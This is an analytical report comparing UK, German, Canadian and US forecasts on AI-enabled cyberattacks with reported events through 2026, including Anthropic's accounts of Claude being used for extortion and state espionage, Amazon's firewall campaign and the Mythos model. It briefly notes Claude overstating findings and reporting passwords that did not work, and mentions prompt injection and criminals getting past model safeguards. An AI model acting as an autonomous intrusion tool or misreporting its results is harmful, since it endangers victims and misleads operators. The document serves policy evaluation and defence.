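The UK government wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware before 2025. This phrase is not on the yardstick. It probably means less likely than the frauds and scams listed just before it, which the government had called highly likely, so the probability could be almost anything below 80%. The Canadian analysts made no forecast about malware in their section on AI, although they cited an article on AI-generated malware by the security company Palo Alto Networks in an endnote supporting a sentence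 about phishing.

The BSI gave more detail than the others on finding vulnerabilities. It knew of projects that used a language model to help look for flaws in programs whose source code is secret. An analyst first has to reverse engineer such a program, which means working out what the code does from the finished program. The results varied greatly with how complex the code was and how thoroughly its makers had scrambled it. The BSI drew no general conclusion about whether AI made open-source software, whose code anyone can read, safer or less safe than software with secret code, but Plattner urged open-source projects to use AI tools on their own code before attackers did.

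A UK government paper described experiments in vulnerability discovery as "significantly less mature" than the use of AI for phishing or for replicating malware. Five days later, President Biden signed the executive order that used automated vulnerability discovery as its example of dangerous hacking ability. The two documents are compatible, because the British paper forecast what attackers would do by 2025, while the order set rules for models that companies had yet to build. But officials who read only the British paper would have had little reason to prioritize testing for vulnerability discovery.

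### Attacks without a human operator

The BSI knew of no tool that could carry out an attack from choosing a target to breaking in. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The BSI judged, in heise online's translation, that agents able to "independently compromise any infrastructure" were "unlikely to be" available in the near future. The wording in the press release was "highly unlikely". On the British yardstick, "unlikely" would mean a probability of about 30% and "highly unlikely" about 15%, though the difference in wording might come from translation.

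The press release also dropped the word "any", which made the forecast broader. An agent that could break into badly protected networks on its own, but not well-defended ones, would contradict the press release without contradicting the sentence heise online quoted.

The BSI thought AI could already automate some parts of an attack, such as mapping a victim's systems and their possible weak points, although well-protected systems usually detected the attempt. It also thought defenders could benefit from automating penetration tests, in which an organisation pays experts to attack it and report what they find. It expected more tools of this kind but, according to heise online, did not say when they would get beyond the demonstration stage.

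The UK government thought generative AI "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of about 25% to 35%, which is high for something that would have transformed cyberattack within little more than a year. The government did not define full automation, which could have meant AI completing one intrusion without human help or doing everything a human hacker does.

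The Canadian forecast was the least likely of the three to be wrong. Analysts wrote that skilled attackers would "almost certainly attempt" to misuse AI in novel ways over the next two years, including by automating parts of an attack. The forecast would be correct even if every attempt failed. The analysts made no forecast about fully automated attacks.

The agencies also made different assumptions about AI progress. Plattner said the BSI assumed "no significant breakthroughs" in AI, especially in language models, in the near future, almost the same assumption the NCSC had made. The UK government thought progress was unlikely to slow before 2025, but was unsure how far better models would lead to better practical uses. It warned of "significant potential for technological surprise" and was almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge. It was right to allow for surprises, but a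 warning this general does not help a hospital or bank prepare.

### Did the agencies confirm one another's findings?

| | BSI, April 2024 | UK government, October 2023 | Canada, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Already of "unprecedented quality" | More effective and on a larger scale | Attackers almost certainly already use AI for it |
| Less-skilled attackers | Lower barriers | Lower barriers, almost certain | Lower barriers, almost certain |
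| Novel malware | None found that AI wrote alone | Criminals "less likely" to succeed | No forecast |
| Finding vulnerabilities | Very uneven results | Immature | No forecast |
| Full automation | Unlikely or highly unlikely | Unlikely | No forecast |
| Horizon | "Near future" | 2025 | 2026 |
| Expression of confidence | Ordinary words in the press release | UK probability yardstick | Canada's own scale |

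heise online thought the BSI "strikingly less alarmist" than the NCSC, but the difference was mainly one of tone. The BSI's press release stated that AI increased the "scope, speed and impact" of malicious activity, which is close to the NCSC's main forecast. Both agencies thought advanced malware still needed human experts.

The agreement would mean most if each agency had reached its view separately, but the two British papers came from the same government and probably shared material. *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government's announcement of the October paper, mentioned intelligence assessments among the paper's sources. According to the October paper, generative AI was "more likely to amplify existing risks than create wholly new ones". The NCSC made nearly the same statement about threats in its annual review the following month.

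Canada and the UK belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. In a joint statement in June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent" and stressed that they share information on cyber threats. The Canadian and British analysts may therefore have read some of the same secret reports.

The Canadian assessment does not cite the NCSC's or the BSI's paper on AI in its endnotes on AI-enabled attacks, although it cites the NCSC's white paper on ransomware elsewhere. Some of its public evidence is weak. The only public source for its judgement that AI was lowering barriers and improving attacks is a 2022 essay by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, published before ChatGPT was released. Any better support for that judgement was classified. The forecast about automation relies on three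 news articles about AI companies' plans and products, and much of the evidence on phishing came from companies that sell security software. The assessment also includes a graph in which reported incidents of harm or near harm from generative AI rose from 36 in 2022 to 107 in 2023, but these figures cover harm in general and are not a count of cyberattacks.

The BSI's paper is the best candidate for independent confirmation because Germany is outside the Five Eyes and the BSI started from tools that anyone could examine. It confirms the claim about phishing fairly well, but it does not show that more people fell for the messages. DFRLab had cited studies in which skilled human writers still did better than a model.

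Agreement on malware and automation is weaker evidence. The BSI, the NCSC and the UK government could all see that the models of 2023 and early 2024 were bad at difficult hacking. They could infer little from this about the models of 2025, so the BSI and the NCSC both assumed there would be no breakthrough. If that assumption was wrong, both forecasts would be wrong, even if the two agencies had worked independently. By 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) was warning that AI could help attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities "much faster than before". By then the BSI was also warning, as quoted in Silicon Saxony's *Dresden Institute for Data Protection*, that AI was drastically changing how people discover flaws and develop exploits.

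## How the 2024 forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Readers can now check four of the NCSC's January 2024 judgements, which concern the volume and impact of attacks, the reliance on existing techniques, the timing of advanced uses, and the spread of AI-enabled tools through criminal markets. The forecast of more attacks covered the period to January 2026, while the judgements about existing techniques and advanced uses extended only to 2025. The models that most alarmed officials appeared later in 2026, so they are a better test of the NCSC's later assessments than of its first.

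### Existing techniques

On 14 February 2024, three weeks after the NCSC's assessment, Microsoft and OpenAI published the first public account of state-linked hackers using chatbots. They had found five groups using OpenAI's models, two linked to China and one each to Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI closed their accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* describe mostly routine tasks. The Russian group researched satellite communications and radar. The North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted text suitable for spear-phishing. Others translated documents or asked the model to correct their code. Microsoft had seen no significant attack that relied on the models it monitored, and OpenAI thought its models offered hackers little that ordinary tools didn't.

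This evidence covers named groups and specific tasks, and it comes from records of what people typed. The NCSC had published nothing like it. It fits the forecast well, because the NCSC expected AI to help states with reconnaissance and social engineering. But the two companies could describe only people who had been caught using OpenAI's service. An intelligence agency running its own model on its own machines would not have appeared in those records. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to report that its product was of little use to hackers.

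The NCSC judged that the threat to 2025 would come from "evolution and enhancement" of existing techniques, and that judgement still looked sound in late 2026. In November 2026 Richard Horne, by then the agency's chief executive, expected incidents to rise, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). In the NCSC's review of the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations had begun in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote services (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

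That percentage is weaker support than it looks, because the categories describe where attackers got in, not whether they used AI. If a gang used AI to discover an unknown flaw in a company's website, investigators would still record an attack on a public-facing application. The judgement was also fairly safe, since a technique still counts as old when someone uses it a thousand times faster. Horne said in the same speech that people could now discover and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". On the public evidence, the forecast was right about the kind of attack but included little about the scale.

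### Advanced uses

The NCSC was probably correct to call advanced uses of AI "unlikely" before 2025, since Microsoft and OpenAI saw none in early 2024 and the best-documented cases date from 2025 or later. This is only modest evidence of good forecasting, because a forecast of 10% or 45% would also have been right, and states could have used AI in advanced ways in 2024 without anyone disclosing it.

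The NCSC had also judged that sophisticated uses of AI were "highly likely" to remain limited to attackers with good training data, expertise and money. Two disclosures by the AI company Anthropic in 2025 cast further doubt on that judgement. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 described a criminal who had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent helped with reconnaissance, collected passwords and broke into networks. It also analysed the victims' stolen financial records to help decide how much to demand, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The NCSC had predicted that attackers would use AI to analyse stolen data in this way.

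In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company had detected the campaign in September and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found or reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

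This case supports part of the NCSC's judgement, because the suspected attacker was a capable state, but it undermines the reasoning behind that judgement. The group used a general commercial product and mostly ordinary hacking tools. Anthropic had already paid to train the model, so the group did not need a private collection of exploits to train its own. The extortionist in the August case had used the same product, apparently working alone.

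Both cases also fell within the two-year forecast period, and in both the AI helped attackers inside a victim's network. The NCSC had rated AI's help with lateral movement as "minimal uplift" for states and organised crime, and "no uplift" for novices. The first rating was too low, and the second probably was too, though Anthropic's account does not show how skilled the extortionist was without Claude.

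Anthropic could read its users' instructions and see what the model did in response, so its evidence about AI's contribution is unusually direct. Outsiders could not check that evidence in the same way, and some security researchers complained that the November report lacked the technical details defenders normally exchange after an attack. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because it suffers when people learn that spies used its product but benefits from a reputation for building powerful models and catching those who misuse them.

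In February 2026, Amazon's security team reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in about five weeks. Amazon had less at stake in how capable Claude or ChatGPT looked than the companies that make them. It thought the attackers had limited technical skill. They got in where owners had left devices exposed with weak passwords, and tended to move on when a victim was properly defended. This is close to what the NCSC expected of novices at the start of an attack, but its rating of "uplift" did not convey the scale.

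### Spread through criminal markets

The NCSC thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to others. Such a trade did develop. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described a UK-based seller who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. He had used Claude to develop it, and Anthropic doubted that he could have built the harder parts without that help.

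The trade was partly unexpected, because the NCSC had imagined skilled people building AI-enabled tools for the less skilled, whereas in this case a man of apparently modest ability had used AI to become a supplier. The extortionist and the group Amazon described did not need a criminal supplier for their AI, because they could use commercial services. In January 2024 the NCSC had considered it only a "realistic possibility" that data, expertise and money would matter less as better models spread, but that change turned out to be at least as important as the criminal market.

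The NCSC adjusted its view in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It was almost certain that most groups, apart from the most capable states, would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. It thought the release of capable open-source models "likely" lowered the barrier to building similar ones. Skilled criminals, in its view, were "highly likely" to concentrate on getting past the safeguards on existing models and then to sell the results as a service.

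In his foreword to the NCSC's 2024 review, the minister Pat McFadden described the spread more loosely, as a "proliferation of advanced cyber intrusion tools" that lowered the barrier "to criminals and states alike". Many such tools contain no AI, so this was poor evidence for the January forecast. The examples from Anthropic are better evidence, but there are too few of them to show how large the market is.

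### Volume and impact

In December 2024 the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* presented the agency's main forecast as something that was already happening, as McFadden did. The agency's own count of incidents is the obvious way to check it.

The NCSC recorded 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the 89 recorded the year before, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Of these, the number classed as "highly significant" rose from 12 to 18. As of October 2025, these increases seemed to confirm the forecast.

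The number of incidents the NCSC rated as nationally significant fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, lower than in the year to August 2024. The number of incidents that needed its support fell from 429 the year before to 337, while the number of reports it received rose about 6%, from 1,727 to 1,831. AI models became much better at hacking over those twelve months, so the number of serious incidents should have risen if AI had been the main influence on it.

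The incident counts do not rule out an effect from AI, because they were not designed to measure one. They do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not, and investigators often could not tell the difference, since a phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The totals also depend on which victims choose to report. The NCSC grades incidents by their consequences for the country, so a crude attack on an important supplier can count while a sophisticated one on a small firm does not. Better defences can also lower the total even as attackers improve.

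Different counts from the same agency also cover different things. In June 2026 Horne said the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it, and linked about 75% of them to hostile states. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) gives the period as the twelve months to May, and ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* also gives it as a year. However, Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported the same figure for a five-month period and attributed all the incidents to states. The year-long period is more likely to be right. A reader who saw only the Computer Weekly headline, or who compared the 200 with the 80 nationally significant incidents, could misjudge the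 trend.

Impact is harder to measure than volume. Jaguar Land Rover, the carmaker, reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025, and the NCSC thought the attack helped to hold UK economic growth to 0.1% in the third quarter. In December 2025 attackers whom the UK and the EU identified as part of Russia's FSB security service tried to disrupt Poland's energy grid. The NCSC estimated that 500,000 people could have lost power. Constantin mentions no use of AI in either attack, and The Straits Times mentions none in the attacks on European supermarkets that preceded the NCSC's 2026 review. These were among the most serious incidents of the period, but they do not confirm the forecasts, because people can do this kind of damage without AI.

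The NCSC gave its highest probability to the forecast that AI would increase the number of attempted attacks, and AI very probably did. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have recorded attackers using AI to work faster or reach more victims. But this is the forecast that outsiders are least able to check, because no public figure shows that AI raised the national total, or by how much.

### The NCSC's revisions from May 2025 to December 2026

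McFadden presented the second assessment at the NCSC's annual conference in May 2025. Tech Monitor quoted him as saying, "Today we are declassifying an intelligence assessment". However, the paper lists the same mixture of secret and public sources as the first and again cites no evidence for particular judgements.

The largest change concerned software flaws. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help most with social engineering and was cautious about malware and exploits. By May 2025 it judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. It also judged it "highly likely" that AI would help skilled attackers discover and use zero-days, provided they could adapt existing models or build their own. The NCSC said the time between the announcement of a flaw and its exploitation had already "shrunk to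 days" and that AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further.

The agency's confidence in its main forecast is less clear. The first key judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity of cyber threats". A few paragraphs later, the analysts wrote that attackers' use of AI would "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of intrusions. Frequency and volume mean nearly the same thing, but "almost certain" is a step above "highly likely" on the yardstick. Perhaps the lower probability also covers the second half of the later sentence, where the analysts predicted improvements to existing techniques rather than new ones, since both predictions together are less probable than either alone.

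The third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), extends the period to 2028. The agency published it in the same month as its 2026 annual review, which contains the November judgements in this table.

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | "Almost certainly" more attacks, with greater impact | "Almost certainly" more frequent and intense; "highly likely" greater volume and impact | "Highly likely" greater speed, scale and efficiency |
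| Finding and exploiting flaws | "Realistic possibility of uplift" for the most capable states | "Highly likely" the most significant development | Exploitation possible at a "once unimaginable" scale |
| State use | Advanced uses "highly likely" restricted to well-resourced attackers | Only highly capable states reach AI's full potential | "Highly likely" that China, Russia and others use it routinely by 2028 |
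| Crime | AI "likely" adds to the ransomware threat | Criminal use "highly likely" to increase | "Highly likely" AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on infrastructure by 2028 |
| AI progress | "No significant breakthrough" assumed | Technical surprise "likely" | A "major step change" in offensive capability |

The phrases in each row do not always refer to the same claim, so a change in probability does not necessarily mean that the analysts changed their minds. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) summarises the overall effect in terms of how quickly and efficiently attackers operate, which is easier to be sure of than the number of attacks. It also describes AI as "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals" of hostile groups, but this offers little reassurance because attackers' goals were never the main worry.

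The ransomware forecast is the NCSC's most concrete forecast about AI, because it specifies a type of attack, a type of victim and a date. Whether anyone can check it depends on what "AI-powered malware" means. If the phrase covers any malicious program that a model helped to write, the forecast may come true without anyone noticing, because in May 2025 the NCSC was already almost certain that attackers were using AI for basic malware. If it means a program that uses a model while it runs, investigators have a better chance of recognising one.

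In May 2025 the NCSC also wrote that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". Four months later Anthropic detected the campaign in which Claude did most of the work. This did not strictly contradict the forecast, because people chose the targets, approved important steps and had to catch the model's errors. But a defender who inferred from the forecast that people would keep doing most of the work would soon have been wrong. An attacker who delegates 80% or 90% of the labour can already run many more intrusions at once, and the forecast covered only complete automation.

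The same assessment contained the sentence "Technical surprise is likely". This was a useful admission and a marked change from assuming that no breakthrough would occur, but it fits poorly with the paper's firmer judgements. If an important surprise was more likely than not, readers needed to know which forecasts would still hold if one occurred.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). They did not specify how many months or give a probability. In January 2024, by contrast, Lindy Cameron had said she did not think AI would transform the risk in the near term.

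Horne was more measured that same month in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. He passed on the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The agency was therefore warning of a transformation within months while calling one of its main consequences no more than "likely" within about two years. Both statements can be true if capabilities change much sooner than attackers' habits.

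The strongest wording came in December 2026, in Peter Haigh's blog post for the NCSC, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its title is hard to reconcile with Cameron's "evolutionary not revolutionary", although Haigh was writing about what AI can do and Cameron about how attackers were using it.

### More flaws found, without a matching rise in exploitation

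By late 2026, AI's capabilities had grown faster than its observed use in attacks. Horne pointed out that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. He added that the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Officials treated these numbers as evidence that AI was transforming security, but Martin reported in the same article that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation.

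Defenders' work to find and fix flaws is the best public evidence against the more alarming forecasts. Somebody had to find and report every patched flaw, and many of the people looking were defenders. In Project DROMOS, a British government trial, AI found hundreds of possible security problems in live government systems, some of them critical. The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who control their own systems and can change them, but it cautioned that they will have to invest to keep it.

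The present calm may not last. Attackers may so far have lacked access to the best models, or been content with weaknesses they already knew about. Because attackers learn from patches, finding more vulnerabilities can protect organisations that patch promptly while putting others at greater risk. The NCSC predicted such a divide in May 2025, when it saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's advice to its clients, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, describes exploiting vulnerabilities as now the leading way into systems, but does not specify how much of this involves AI.

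Horne himself forecast that Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" is not a term on the probability yardstick. He gave the warning at the launch of a review that set out £130 million of spending on AI for defence, including £70 million for a new centre to look for flaws across the economy. An agency seeking support for new programmes has a reason to stress the danger, though it would presumably also want them if it believed the danger was real.

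Much of the concern in 2026 started with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability, and let them use it to secure their software. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, Anthropic said Mythos could find zero-days in code and turn them into working exploits, and the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities.

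Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that Mythos' ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but that the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. The second finding is a reason to be cautious about the count of thousands of flaws, since the total also depends on how much code people examine and how much computing power they use. It is consistent with the surge in patches that officials described, because defenders were using other models too.

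Tests also tend to overstate a model's abilities. The Record noted that one evaluation included no monitoring tools or risk of detection, which made it difficult to assess how the model would perform against a well-defended network. The criminals Amazon described gave up on well-defended victims, which suggests that the difference matters in practice. But access to strong models was unlikely to stay restricted for long. A guest commentary published by RUSI argued against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and progress reported by the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. Companies' announcements are weak evidence of what their products can do, though it would be surprising if only one developer could build such a model.

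### The forecast and its assumption

In its 2024 paper, the NCSC assumed there would be "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI". It could argue that AI progressed faster than it had assumed, so the forecast no longer applied.

The NCSC assumed that transformative AI would not arrive during the two-year period, and that assumption probably still held when its ratings failed. The period ended in January 2026, before Anthropic restricted Mythos and before the Five Eyes alert. The ratings that now look wrong, especially for lateral movement, had already failed in 2025 because of what people did with commercial models. Those models were far better than the ones available in January 2024, but nobody could reasonably call them general intelligence, which the NCSC gave as its example of transformative AI.

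Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead of trend, which is a surprise but implies that a steep trend already existed. Anyone who had extended that trend would have expected similar abilities before the end of 2026 without predicting a breakthrough. Germany's BSI had also assumed no significant breakthroughs. Both agencies treated fast progress as exceptional, so neither had a forecast for the case in which models simply kept improving.

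The NCSC's more damaging mistake was to assume, without labelling it as an assumption, that attackers would have to train a model on exploits to get advanced help from AI. By 2025 commercial models had made this unnecessary. The forecasts that relied on this assumption held up poorly, while those about phishing, reconnaissance and the reading of stolen data held up well because they did not depend on it.

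## CISA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence and the work that followed

CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* on 14 November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 and ten weeks before the NCSC published its forecast. The roadmap sets out the agency's planned AI work for 2023 and 2024, including the tasks Biden had just given it. It does not estimate how likely any kind of attack was, which attackers would gain most from AI, or how soon. Because the roadmap is a plan rather than a forecast, it is most fairly judged by whether CISA did the work and how much that work had to do with AI-enabled attacks.

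### Five lines of effort

CISA sorted its plans into five "lines of effort" and proposed a way to measure success in each.

| Line of effort | Examples of planned work | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in CISA's own work | An inventory of the agency's uses of AI; tests of AI for finding flaws in government systems | More responsible uses of AI tools |
| Assure AI systems | Security guidance for organisations that build or buy AI | Closer adherence to CISA's guidance |
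| Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | Sharing information on AI-driven threats; exercises with companies | Number of publications and engagements |
| Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | Joint guidance with foreign agencies | Share of AI guidance written with partners |
| Expand AI expertise among staff | Recruitment and training | More AI expertise in the workforce |

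Only CISA's work on malicious use concerns AI-enabled attacks, and it also covers the protection of AI systems. For example, CISA planned a group called JCDC.AI within the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with technology and security companies. The group was to share information on AI-driven threats, but its first stated purpose was to deal with threats and vulnerabilities "affecting AI systems".

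This balance reflects CISA's defensive role, in which its staff had learned more about securing software than about how attackers were using chatbots. The Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence assumed that adversaries would adopt AI and that the threat would grow. In it, CISA promised to publish material about "emerging risks" but did not describe any of them in detail.

CISA planned to measure its work on malicious use by counting the publications and engagements that raised awareness of AI risks. That count can show that staff were busy and roughly how often they reached companies, but not whether anyone followed the advice or whether attackers succeeded less often as a result. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to security, such as an agency splitting one guide into two.

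CISA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence calls its measures of effectiveness "notional", promises more specific ones in the agency's annual operating plans, and admits that effectiveness is "challenging" to measure. That is a reasonable excuse, because nobody can count the attacks that good advice prevented. But the roadmap has a better measure for the security of AI systems, which is whether organisations follow CISA's guidance more closely. It could have used the same measure for the agency's advice on AI-enabled attacks.

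### AI as software

CISA based the roadmap on the premise that AI is a kind of software and should be "secure by design". For decades, software makers had sold products with avoidable weaknesses and left customers to deal with them. CISA wanted AI developers to take responsibility for their customers' security from the start, be open about flaws, and treat security as a business priority.

The premise allowed CISA to extend procedures it already had. One was the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that lets users check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Another was coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately so the maker can fix it before it becomes public. CISA planned to test this process on a flaw in an AI system.

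John Harrison, who coordinates CISA's cybersecurity work with a state government, used the same premise in his 2024 talk *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which includes a slide titled "AI is Powerful Software". Two of his examples support it, because either failure could have happened to a company that had nothing to do with AI. In one, a bug in an open-source component exposed the payment data of ChatGPT users. In the other, somebody tampered with a component of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, and developers who installed a test version over five days in December 2022 were at risk.

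His example of prompt injection against GPT-4 fits the premise less well. The attacker manipulates the model with text, so there may be no faulty line of code for the developer to correct. CISA had written in the roadmap that AI systems might differ from traditional software but that "fundamental security practices still apply".

The premise is much less useful against AI-enabled attacks. Secure design protects the people who use an AI product. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write phishing emails to a hospital, the chatbot may be working as its developer intended, and the hospital is not the developer's customer. Secure design still helps indirectly, because better-built software of every kind has fewer flaws for attackers to exploit, with or without AI.

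CISA's director, Jen Easterly, described AI in stronger terms than her agency's plan did. In the press release for the roadmap, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" and said it presented "enormous risks". Risks on that scale might have led CISA to ask whether its existing programmes were enough, but it mostly planned to adapt them.

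### Guidance for developers and infrastructure operators

CISA and the NCSC published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* on 26 November 2023, twelve days after the roadmap. According to Harrison, another 21 agencies added their names, and the 18 countries represented included all of the G7. The guidelines cover four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The two agencies could hardly have got so many others to agree in twelve days, so the work must have been well under way when CISA promised joint international guidance in its roadmap.

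The guidelines cover how developers should secure the AI systems they build. Their one overlap with AI-enabled attack is the protection of model weights. A thief who steals the weights can use the model for hacking without the developer watching, so protecting the weights also denies attackers a tool. But the extortionist and the spies whom Anthropic described in 2025 signed up for a commercial service rather than stealing a model, so secure development would not have stopped them.

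In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security issued the guidelines for critical infrastructure that Biden's order had called for. They describe three classes of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design of AI systems. A water company could face all three. A gang could use a model to write emails that trick the company's engineers, or it could feed false readings to an AI system that controls wastewater treatment. The same system might also make a dangerous mistake without any attacker, because its designers never tested it on an unusual flood.

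These classes help an operator decide whom to ask for help. The water company's security team can work on the emails, but the engineers who bought the treatment system have to deal with the design failure. The classes do not show which risk deserves the most money, because they sort risks without estimating how likely they are. An operator who wanted to know in 2024 whether AI had made phishing much more dangerous would have learned more from the NCSC's table.

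The infrastructure guidelines also show why a count of publications would reveal little. They would presumably have been counted, since CISA had named a guide to AI risks for critical infrastructure as an intended result of its work on malicious use, but two of their three classes of risk do not require an attacker to use AI.

CISA published little evidence about attackers in this period. In his August 2024 slides, Harrison illustrated the "adversarial use of AI" with a blog post about ChatGPT-powered malware that got past security software and a newspaper article about disinformation. By then, Microsoft and OpenAI had named five state-linked groups that used OpenAI's models. Harrison's examples were weak ones for a national cyber defence agency to choose, though a general talk need not include everything an agency knows.

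### Exercises with AI companies

On 13 June 2024, CISA ran a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with the private sector, which its *Artificial Intelligence* page describes as the federal government's first of this kind. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an invented emergency and explain what they would do at each stage. The aim is to find out, before a real incident, who would call whom and what they would be willing to share.

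Sharing information is especially important for AI incidents because several organizations may each hold part of the explanation. Suppose a bank finds that its AI assistant has been sending customers' details to a stranger. The bank can see which records left its network, but perhaps only the company that supplies the model can see the instructions that caused the leak. CISA may know of a similar case at another bank. Lawyers for the bank and the supplier may advise them to keep quiet.

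CISA held a second exercise with AI companies and with infrastructure organisations that were adding AI to their operations. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants worked on how to respond to a "multistage AI incident" and looked for gaps in government and industry plans. They also tested a draft of the AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook, which CISA drew on the exercises to write. The playbook is a guide to how companies, the US government and foreign partners should work together during such an incident.

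The exercises were a concrete result, and it was sensible to test a draft on the people who would have to use it. However, CISA had promised exercises "focused on AI-enhanced attacks" in its roadmap, and the published aims of these two refer to incidents "involving an AI-enabled system". An attacker might have used AI in the scenarios, but the participants' main task was to respond when an AI system was part of the incident. After an AI-enhanced attack such as a well-written phishing email, a hospital would have no such system to investigate.

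The partnership may still have helped against AI-enabled attacks. The participating companies could see how customers used their models, which CISA could not, and people who have met at an exercise find it easier to contact each other later. The public record does not show whether JCDC.AI led any company to pass on a warning about an attacker.

### The trial of AI for finding vulnerabilities

From late 2023 to early 2024, CISA carried out the trial that Biden's order had required Homeland Security to run, and the department delivered the report to the White House on 26 July 2024. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, a short public fact sheet, describes the trial's design and main findings.

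The team asked whether products that use AI to detect vulnerabilities work better than products that do not. To get an answer in time, it set four conditions:

- The task had to have a clear, testable definition of accuracy.
- The AI had to fit into a service that CISA already offered.
- The team would concentrate on newer kinds of product, such as those built on large language models.
- Every product had to be available by the end of 2023.

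The team tried the products during CISA's security assessments of other federal agencies' networks and in a controlled environment. Testing on a real network shows whether a tool works with old equipment and odd configurations, but testers can't count the flaws it misses because they don't know how many the network contains. In a controlled environment, they can plant known flaws and check how many the tool finds. CISA did not say whether its team did this.

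The results were modest. CISA concluded that AI was best used to supplement existing tools rather than replace them. In some cases analysts needed a lot of time to learn a new tool, and the improvement "may be negligible". Some tools were also unpredictable in ways that were hard to diagnose. An unpredictable scanner creates work even when it finds real flaws, because analysts have to check its output and cannot assume that a system has no flaws when the scanner finds none.

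Readers cannot judge from the fact sheet how strong these findings are, because CISA did not name the products or give the number of tests, the number of flaws or any scores. "In some cases" could mean one product in ten or nine in ten. CISA also tested only the detection of vulnerabilities, although the order also covered help with fixing them. Fixing them often takes longer, since an agency may have to take a system offline or wait for a supplier's patch.

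The trial has some bearing on attackers, who also need to find flaws. If CISA's analysts gained little from the AI products on sale in 2023, a criminal with the same products would probably not have gained much either. The NCSC and Germany's BSI were similarly cautious about vulnerability discovery in early 2024. But the trial compared finished products on a task that CISA already performed. It did not test how much a skilled hacker could do with a general model and several weeks to experiment, and because of its cut-off date, it was outdated by the time the White House received the report. CISA acknowledged that the tools were "improving constantly" and promised to keep testing them.

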